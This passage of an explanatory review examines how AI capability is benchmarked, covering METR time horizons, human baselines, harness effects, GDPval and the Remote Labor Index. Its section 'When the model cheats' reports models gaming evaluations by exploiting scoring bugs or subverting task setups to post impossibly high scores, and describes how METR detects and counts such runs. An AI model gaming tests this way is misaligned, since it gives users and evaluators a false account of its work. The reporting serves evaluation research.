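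A second test, SWE-Milestone, has 98 stages of work on seven software projects. Agents scored about 80 percent or higher when they attempted the stages separately, but the best score for continuous work was 38 percent. Part of that drop could still come from the ordinary accumulation of errors across stages, because nobody had used the separate scores to predict a score for continuous work. In a simpler experiment, models had to keep track of a changing state. They were less accurate at the same step when their earlier outputs contained more errors, and because length was fixed, the errors themselves must have lowered accuracy.

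These results suggest that an agent's earlier mistakes are a large part of what makes long tasks hard, at least in software, so the ability to recover from them matters as much as the number of steps. This ability appears to have improved between two older models, GPT-4 and OpenAI's later o1. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of the o1 failures in the sample came from giving up too early. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, so the two samples are not directly comparable.

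The number of steps in a task is also a poor guide to how much they depend on one another. Renaming a hundred unrelated files takes many steps, but a mistake in one does not affect the others. Changing how a program stores its data may take only four steps, and a mistake in the first can spoil the rest.

### Length across different fields

AI models' time horizons differ widely between fields, but they should be similar if length itself made tasks hard. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, fitted time horizons to nine existing tests. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, competition mathematics and programming, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Horizons doubled every two to six months in the first group and at a similar rate for computer use, but about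 every 20 months for Tesla's driving software.

Those horizons are now out of date, and METR warned that any single one was noisy. Many of the human times were rough estimates, and for one set of mathematics problems, a researcher timed himself on 28. Still, timing errors alone cannot explain a gap of 40-fold or more. In one of the computer-use tests, more than 75 percent of 550 failures included inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that could write a program in an hour might therefore fail a two-minute desktop task because it could not click the right button.

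In some tests, task length hardly predicted success. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the model's score would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR also tested a smaller model on 3,000 questions with a known length of relevant footage. Success fell by about 0.9 percentage points each time that length doubled, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

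METR's explanation is that a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Video length is also a poor substitute for human working time, since a person can skip ahead. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, avoids this second problem because it has estimates of how long experts take. Even there, human time stopped predicting success for the strongest models.

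The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks from O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do in each occupation. It includes only tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10 percent. The July 2026 results cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models and more than 60,000 ratings. People with experience of the job rated each model answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it, with 7 or more meaning usable without edits.

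Sixty percent of the answers were usable. Making a task ten times as long lowered the odds of success by about a quarter, which would reduce a 60 percent success rate to only 53.4 percent. Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's original data in the same way and found a slope four times as steep. With that slope, the same increase in length would reduce 60 percent to about 34 percent.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why METR's slope is steeper than the one in their labour-market study. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made its slope only slightly flatter. Errors in the reported working times could flatten the slope in the labour-market study, but a typical time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Subject matter does not explain it either, because computing and mathematical occupations had almost the same gentle slope as the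 whole sample. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have a definite right result and theirs often do not.

The form of the answers may matter as much. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to reply in no more than 700 words. In one example from Mertens and colleagues, the task was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A rater said this would take a worker a week, but a model only had to describe the programme. A five-minute task was to work out three restaurant bills with discounts and two tax rates. A rater can check the bills to the cent, but it is hard to find fault with a plausible leadership plan without trying it. The week-long task may therefore have required no more correct steps in a row from the model than the bills did, and lenient marking may explain some of the model's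 success on it.

The study is good evidence that the length of time a task takes people does not by itself prevent a model from giving a usable written answer, but much weaker evidence that an agent could carry out a week of work. Horizons are also hard to interpret because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. If a model improves from 60 to about 66 percent at every length, its horizon at any given success rate becomes ten times as long. For this reason, although the authors calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

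### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors to see how much the tidiness of test tasks matters. These factors include unclear goals, irreversible mistakes, scarce resources and other agents acting in the same environment. They can make even a short task difficult. For example, an agent with an unclear goal may not detect its mistakes, and one that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot try again.

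Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In the failed runs that the researchers read, agents struggled especially when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given. But success rates rose at a similar pace over time on more and less messy tasks, and progress on the messier ones showed no sign of levelling off.

Messiness lowered performance without visibly slowing its growth. If it cut a model's horizon to a quarter, for example, and horizons doubled every seven months, performance on messy work would stay about 14 months behind performance on tidy work. This pattern may not hold for most jobs, because even METR's messiest tasks had results that a program could score. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out much slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

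### A long port and a short conversation

Porting software means rebuilding it in another programming language or for another kind of machine without changing its behaviour. AI agents ported the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Bun already had tests that could check the new version, so an agent could find and correct a mistake before building on it. Ord's formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but in this port many mistakes would only have required another attempt.

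The port shows that AI agents can sometimes complete a very large amount of work when they can check it as they go. It does not establish a time horizon of weeks or months. The 11 days are the time the project took, and much of a port may consist of separate pieces that METR would count as shorter tasks. The old program also defined what the new one should do, so the port did not require the decisions that make much long work non-routine.

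Persuading someone is non-routine even when it takes only minutes, because the persuader must work out which argument will move a particular listener. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. AI systems can therefore do some short tasks well even when those tasks call for judgement.

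Success at persuading people in a short exchange doesn't reliably predict success over a longer period. A fundraiser who works with the same donors for a year has to remember what they were told and keep any promises made to them. A careless claim in the first month can make every later conversation harder.

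## Is the comparison with humans a fair one?

A time horizon rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete, so errors in the human times carry over to the model's score. If METR's contractors need two hours for a task that people better suited to it would finish in one, a model that completes it gets credit for a two-hour task. Scoring can also distort the comparison, because an automated check may accept code that a human reviewer would reject.

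### Who METR timed and how it paid them

Kwa and colleagues explain that METR measured people in three ways, one for each part of its original suite. For HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

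For tasks of under a minute, METR timed its own employees with a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered, because the contractors' setup could add tens of seconds. In RE-Bench, each person had eight hours to get the best score they could, with AI tools allowed, so there are no completion times. A model passes if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

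According to *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the method, METR found the HCAST contractors mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. A contractor who succeeded at a task also got a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone had spent on it. Whoever finished fastest got a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average time.

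On a task that takes four hours on average, a contractor paid $100 an hour who finishes first, in three hours, earns $900: $300 in wages, $200 for success and $400 for speed. Finishing in five hours, behind someone else, earns $700. Giving up after an hour earns only $100, but it leaves the rest of the day for a task with a better chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

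### Why only successful attempts count

Contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks in the original suite, and METR calculated task lengths from those successes alone. It did so partly because estimating how the chance of success rises with time on each task would have taken far more attempts than it could collect. METR also thought many of the failures had no equivalent in models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption.

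Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and the other two are still stuck when they stop after eight. METR would record three hours, even though the other two needed more than eight. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

METR has not timed people on most of its longest tasks, and the share it has timed has fallen. It had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, compared with five of 31 in TH1.1. For the other long tasks in the original suite, its estimates drew on how long similar tasks had taken and on looser trial runs done to check that the tasks worked.

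This is hard to avoid because timing people is expensive. At $50 to $100 an hour, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts fail and take just as long, three successes cost $12,000 to $24,000 for one task, and the suite has more than 200 tasks.

Errors in these estimates can also affect the trend. Older models' horizons depend on short tasks that people actually did, while the newest models' horizons depend heavily on long tasks with estimated times. If METR had estimated all the long tasks at twice their true length, the best models' horizons would be overstated by up to one doubling, or about four months of progress at recent rates.

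### Newcomers and insiders

METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on. To see how much this mattered, METR gave them five issues that its staff needed resolved in one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

One issue involved a chart-drawing script that crashed because it could not find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another issue required changing a statistical calculation. This took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed corrections before METR could use it.

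METR also gave the issues to three models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did about as well as their results on METR's suite would predict from the contractors' completion times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. This supports reading a time horizon as a measure of how long tasks take newcomers. Five small issues are too few to establish that the ratios between contractors' and maintainers' times hold for longer work, but if they did, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to tasks that take an insider between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

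The insider's advantage also varies by task. The statistical change took the maintainer four times as long as the crashed script, but took the contractor only 1.4 times as long. A model whose horizon grew from the crashed script to the statistical change would gain two doublings measured in maintainers' time and about half a doubling in contractors' time.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. Its task lengths are estimates for an engineer with a few hours to get to know the code. By these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates fell furthest below their contractors' times on the easiest bugs, which probably shortens the weaker models' horizons and makes growth look faster. The context the human is assumed to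 have can therefore change a doubling time as well as a horizon.

Learning how a test works takes time too. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that how long humans take is such a poor guide to difficulty on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

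These features of the baseline push the comparison in different directions:

| Feature of METR's human baseline | Effect on the human figure | The AI system looks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors do not know the project | Longer times | Stronger |
| Contractors have to learn how the test works | Longer times, mostly on short tasks | Stronger |
| Overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest | Longer times on long tasks | Stronger |
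| Only successful attempts count | Shorter times, mostly on long tasks | Weaker |
| Contractors have strong qualifications and earn bonuses for speed | Probably shorter times | Weaker |
| People could use AI tools in RE-Bench | Higher pass mark | Weaker |

Context probably has the largest effect, but whether it is an error depends on the decision being made. A company choosing between an AI agent and a new freelancer needs to know how long a newcomer would take, while a company deciding whether to take work away from its own maintainers needs to know how long the maintainers would take, which METR's suite does not provide.

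### If people were scored like models

METR fitted the same kind of curve to its contractors' successes and failures as it does to a model's. Since it paid them for up to eight hours per task, it expected a 50% horizon of around eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. By August 2025, GPT-5 had passed that figure, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 was further ahead. The curve through its two published horizons puts its success rate at 67 percent on 1.5-hour tasks and 37 percent on 12-hour tasks. The contractors completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and a little over a fifth of the 12-hour tasks. Taken literally, these figures put AI systems ahead of skilled professionals on METR's tasks by the end of 2025.

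METR thinks the human horizon is artificially low because so many failures resulted from the pay scheme, and people paid for at most eight hours had little reason to finish a 12-hour task. The comparison depends heavily on how many failures had such causes. If half of the failed attempts would have succeeded under better conditions, the contractors' success rates would rise to 75 percent on 1.5-hour tasks and about 60 percent on 12-hour tasks, ahead of Opus 4.5 at both lengths.

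Settling the question would take new human attempts, with pay that rewards persistence. Until then, the contractors' results mainly show that people also fail at long, unfamiliar problems when they work alone. A model that completes half of such tasks may be unreliable and still do about as well as a person hired for the day.

### Witkin's critique and the opposite one

Witkin argues that METR's human data are too weak to support conclusions about how AI compares with people. After discarding failed attempts, METR had about three successful ones per HCAST task, many by the same people and nearly all from one professional network. He considers it unscientific to generalise from such a sample to all software engineers.

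METR makes a narrower claim, about skilled professionals who are new to a project, but three attempts are still very few. Random errors in individual times partly cancel out over many tasks, unlike a bias shared by the whole network, though such a bias would tend to shift every model's horizon in the same direction without changing the growth rate. People with good degrees and several years' experience are probably faster than the average engineer, which would make AI systems look weaker by comparison.

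Witkin also objects that hourly pay rewards slow work, but the bonuses weaken this objection. In the earlier example, a contractor who can no longer win the speed bonus can earn $200 by spending two more hours on the task. Spending those two hours on a new task would earn the same wage plus a chance of two more bonuses, so working slowly pays only if there is no other task to move on to. METR instead reports that contractors gave up too soon. A fixed fee for each completed task would be a cleaner test of how fast people can work.

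Witkin's point about public tasks is stronger. About 34 percent of HCAST tasks have published solutions, which models may have seen in training. He traced 35 of the 46 task families in METR's original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks. Memorised answers would raise a model's score on only some tasks, so nobody could tell how much of the score was real ability.

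Memorisation probably has a limited effect on the trend. METR found a 40 percent drop when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone. Even if memorisation caused the whole drop, that is about three-quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at recent rates.

No model in METR's original paper succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks. Witkin thinks this result deserved the headline because those tasks are closer to real engineering work. His objection is a fair one to treating a horizon as the length of real work a model can do, but a weaker one to the trend, since success rates on the messier tasks were rising about as fast as on the others.

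Others have argued that METR underestimates the models. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that counting only successful human attempts has this effect. The effect is largest on long tasks, so they may have underestimated both the strongest models and the pace of improvement.

ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but METR's correction for errors in the human times lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25 to 40 percent. Applying both would put Opus 4.6's horizon between 23 percent below and 10 percent above METR's figure. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from separate analyses and may overlap, but it gives no strong reason to change METR's figure much.

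A fixed success rate could also be unfair to the models. To reach a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a model must succeed more than twice as often as METR's contractors did on tasks of that length. Comparing models with the human success rate at each length would avoid this, and some models would look much stronger. But that comparison depends entirely on the contractors' failures, which are the least trustworthy part of the data. METR's fixed rate is cruder, but it ignores those failures, so it doesn't count the ones caused by boredom as evidence that people can't do the tasks.

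### Standards for a human baseline

Evaluations other than METR's have these problems too. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They found that researchers often claim superhuman performance using baselines that are too weak or too poorly documented to support the claim. They propose a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines.

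METR's baseline is better documented than it is rigorous. METR has published who the contractors were, how it paid them, how often they failed and which task lengths are estimates, and most of the criticisms above rely on those disclosures. The baseline's weaknesses are the small number of attempts per task, a sample drawn from METR's own contacts and the lack of measured times for long tasks.

METR changed the tasks, and who judged the work on some of them, in the suite behind Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 results. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

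Human judges can assess work that no program can mark, but the problem of context returns, because METR's researchers know what their organisation needs and an AI model may not. To compare the model with a newcomer, the researchers would also have to score evaluations designed by outside experts, using the same method and preferably without knowing who designed each one. Timing people on longer tasks is also more expensive, so estimates of how long the tasks take are likely to remain important.

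### Passing a test and being accepted

On most of METR's tasks, a person or model succeeds if the result passes an automated check. In a software company, a colleague usually also reviews the code and may reject it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge into the main code or send back.

A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its informal research, examined pull requests that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 70 percent of a set of bugs would give maintainers usable fixes for only about 35 percent.

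An earlier study from August 2025, summarised in METR's *Investigación* (the Spanish version of its list of research), suggests why. Agents often wrote code that scored well but was not ready to use because it included too few tests, was badly formatted or was poor in other ways. Maintainers care about these problems because someone will have to change the code later, but a scoring program that only runs the code cannot detect most of them.

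A human contributor whose first submission is rejected normally reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR warns against relying on test scores without further work to get better results from the agent or feedback from a person. An agent that could fix its formatting after one comment would lose much less than half of its successes to rejection. Human newcomers also fail reviews, including the contractor who spent 113 minutes on METR's statistical calculation.

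METR's contractors, like the models, had to satisfy only the scoring program, so their times leave out any polishing a maintainer would have demanded. Stricter marking would lengthen the human times and lower the models' success rates, so its effect on a time horizon is less obvious than its effect on a success rate. The models would probably come out worse, because METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole of their work. Unless human work is judged the same way, we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to AI.

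Automatic tests can also reject good work. When METR revised its suite for TH1.1, it changed or removed some tasks because their scoring programs contained errors. A faulty test that fails a correct answer makes a model look weaker, but it may also fail people's correct answers, and METR would then leave those attempts out of the human average.

### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. For instance, a model asked to make a program faster might alter the clock that the scoring program reads. METR reported in June 2025 that recent models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task setup to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models could state that this was not what the user wanted.

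METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. METR then has to decide how to count them. Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out normally gives one in between.

How METR counted cheating made little difference to most models' time horizons until models began to cheat often on the hardest tasks. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR said the figures were not robust.

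The two higher values are far above TH1.1's longest task of 30 hours, so they depend on a small number of failures on long tasks. Reclassifying a few of those runs can change the horizon by days.

For someone who wants the work done, a run in which the model cheats is a failure, and a worse one than an ordinary failure if the result looks finished, so the lowest value is the relevant one. But that value may understate what the model could do if it were prevented from cheating, because a model that finds a shortcut never has to attempt the real task. Someone assessing the model's capabilities therefore has reason to look at the higher values too.

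Dropping the cheating runs resembles what METR did with contractors who used forbidden AI tools. Dropping them is neutral only if the model would have done as well on those attempts without cheating as it did on the others. If models cheat mainly when they cannot find an honest solution, dropping the runs removes failures.

### The software around the model

People taking a test can rely on their memory, and many take notes. What a model can remember during a long task depends partly on its harness. METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test, so that a model does not fail for trivial reasons.

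When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. GPT-4o also did better in Vivaria. Only the differences for o3 and GPT-4o were too consistent across tasks to attribute to chance. All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in a horizon, but they could reverse the order of two similar models.

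A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available as it works.

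ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure because its Standard harness does not depend on the company that made the model. That makes it the better number for ranking Astra against other models, but it's less clear that a standard harness is fair when comparing a model with people. A person who plays for an hour can remember the first five minutes. If the harness gives the model no comparable way to keep track, the score may reflect the harness as much as the model.

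The most useful results for a user come from the harness they will have. The higher score is relevant if the product includes OpenAI's features, though only for work resembling the test. For a user who plans to put the bare model into their own software, the lower score is the safer guide. Neither score measures the model alone, since a model cannot play the games without some harness.

### How the budget changes the winner

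The result of a comparison can also depend on how much time or money each side may spend, as RE-Bench showed in 2024. METR collected 71 attempts by human experts at the benchmark's machine-learning research problems and compared them with those by agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

In the original RE-Bench paper (Wijk et al., 2024), the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when each had a total of two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. An agent could write and test code within minutes, while a person might spend the first hour or two understanding the problem. The experts then made better use of the remaining time.

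Those results come from models that are now two years old. Claude Opus 4.6 has since cleared the eight-hour pass mark in most of its attempts at four of the public tasks. On those tasks, the point at which people overtake the agent must now be well beyond where it was in 2024, if it still exists.

For more recent models, METR has measured budgets in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", published in July 2026, as the amount of money at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that amount. The agent's cost includes running the model and the computing power for its experiments.

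The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that a further 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

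Six AI models started from a training-speed record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best agents were more cost-effective than people only for small improvements.

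METR is very uncertain about the cost of human work, which affects every horizon it calculated. If a 1 percent gain took people 32 hours, it would cost about $5,000, and the agents would remain competitive up to larger budgets. Improvements to the speedrun were also unusually hard to find, because skilled volunteers had already spent almost two years looking for them. On a neglected program, an agent might find several cheap gains before a person became more cost-effective.

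The agents' ideas were often usable even when they added little speed. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of them could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original. The human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

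## Do AI systems match professionals on well-specified work?

Programs can grade most of METR's tasks but not most office work, such as a nurse's care summary or a sales manager's forecast. To compare AI models with people on such work, researchers collect finished work from professionals, give a model the same brief and files, and have someone judge what it produces. In 2026, the best published success rates ranged from 74 percent on one test of professional work to below 10 percent on the hardest part of another. The tests cover different fields and have different criteria for success.

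### Preferred to a professional's work

*GDPval*, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations that have the highest total earnings and are done mostly on a computer.

Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Other professionals then reviewed the tasks. Each task gives the model a written request, and about two-thirds also include reference files such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a task for an account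 manager at a manufacturer of medical equipment. The model gets a client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and has to deliver a quote as a spreadsheet.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the tasks take people seven hours on average, based on reports from the task writers that other professionals checked. A few very long tasks raise that average. Half of the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

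Graders from the same occupation as the task saw the request, the reference files and the finished work without being told who made it, and ranked the versions. One comparison took more than an hour. Each model did the public tasks three times, and three graders judged each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because Claude models often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

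When the evaluation launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6 percent. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest rate, 74 percent, according to Brand and Burnham. OpenAI runs the official evaluation, so it measured its own model, although Anthropic's model ranked first at launch. The 74 percent result predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026.

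A win-or-tie rate of 50 percent is below parity, because ties count in the model's favour. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent, for a win-or-tie rate of 74 percent. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each win 43 percent, for a rate of 57 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore well above parity on this test, with more than two wins for every loss. Claude Opus 4.1 had lost 52.4 percent of its comparisons, so it was still behind the professionals.

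### What a win rate hides

A win rate counts a loss the same way whether the model's work was slightly less detailed or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of professionals to rate GPT-5's losing work. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and another 26 percent were "bad", meaning unfit for use. Nearly half were for work that was usable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23 percent, the second rater preferred GPT-5's version.

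GPT-5 failed to win about 61 percent of its comparisons. If the ratings hold for all of those, about one in 55 pieces of its work was catastrophic, and more than one in six were unusable or worse. The ratings cover only GPT-5's work, so they do not show how often professionals make equally bad mistakes.

Someone has to find these errors before using the work, which takes up much of the time the model saves. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person on the public tasks, where Patwardhan and colleagues put the average human time at 404 minutes for this calculation. Reviewing its work took 109 minutes. Suppose a professional reviews every result and redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's version is not good enough, with *w* as the model's win rate:

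expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

For GPT-5, that is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. If the model and review times stay the same, a model needs a win rate of about 28 percent to save any time. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5 percent, so using it would have made the professional slower. The calculation leaves out the harm from a catastrophic error that the reviewer misses.

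GDPval also gives the model only one message, so the model cannot ask what the client meant or revise a draft in response to comments. This matters less when the brief is complete, and graders rated 89 percent of the public tasks as well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42 percent of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Only GPT-5 worked from the shorter briefs, so the experiment does not show how much worse professionals would have done with them.

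### Accepted by a client

A month after GDPval appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI published a much less favourable result in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The test uses 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including product animations, architectural drawings, games, music and data analysis. Each freelancer supplied the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the finished product. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and their median price was $200.

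Three evaluators judge whether the AI system's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had paid for. A project passes if a majority of evaluators agree that it does, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects.

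Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the AI systems' work and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 percent. In 17.6 percent, files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and some 3D images showed a house whose appearance was inconsistent from one angle to another.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Two evaluators who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex.

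The automation rate has since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. Some reports from that month, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give the model 16.1 percent. That figure came from an unfinished evaluation that had covered 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the model had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

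Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard on 10 November 2026, succeeding on 99 of 240 projects (41.3 percent), according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 percent, so both still failed about four projects in five.

### Why the two tests disagreed

In autumn 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons but on only one freelance project in 40. The freelance projects took people longer, but half of them took less than a day and a half, well within GDPval's range. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the freelance projects did not fall as human time rose, similar to the gentle decline in the labour-market study by Mertens and colleagues. On GDPval, however, win rates were lower on longer tasks, so length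 may explain some of the gap.

Incomplete briefs can't explain much of it, because in both tests the model receives all the information it needs and little else. Mazeika and colleagues checked each project's brief and files and went back to freelancers when something was missing.

The age of the models does not explain the original gap either, because some models were given both tests. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 percent on the freelance projects. Age does affect comparisons of the latest scores, which come from models released many months apart. The 74 percent on GDPval dates from February 2026, when the best model completed about 4 percent of the freelance projects, and the 41.3 percent dates from November.

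File types and tools explain more. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and models usually produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. A large share of the freelance projects involve images, video and 3D models, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. The few AI successes in 2025 included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts. Models therefore did better when they could produce the result by writing text or code, or by calling a program that generates images or sound.

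Poor tools also held the models back. Brand and Burnham report that in the first evaluations, each agent had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop and some other professional programs did not run on the agents' Linux computers. The organisers later extended the time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 completed only about 4 percent of the projects.

By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent of the projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50. We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement since 2025 came from the models and how much from the setup.

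The tests also define success differently. In GDPval, a model succeeds if a grader likes its work at least as much as a professional's. Because this standard is relative, a model can win with unusable work if the professional's is even worse, and it can lose with work that a client would happily accept. The freelance test comes closer to an absolute standard based on what the user needs, because the work has to be acceptable to a client, although evaluators use the freelancer's version as a guide.

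An absolute standard can be easier to meet than a relative one. On GDPval, about 71 percent of the second ratings of GPT-5's losing work rated it as usable or better than the professional's. If its winning work was usable too, GPT-5 produced usable work about 82 percent of the time, more than twice its win rate of 39 percent. If GDPval had measured whether the work was usable instead of how it compared with the professional's, the gap between the two tests would have been wider.

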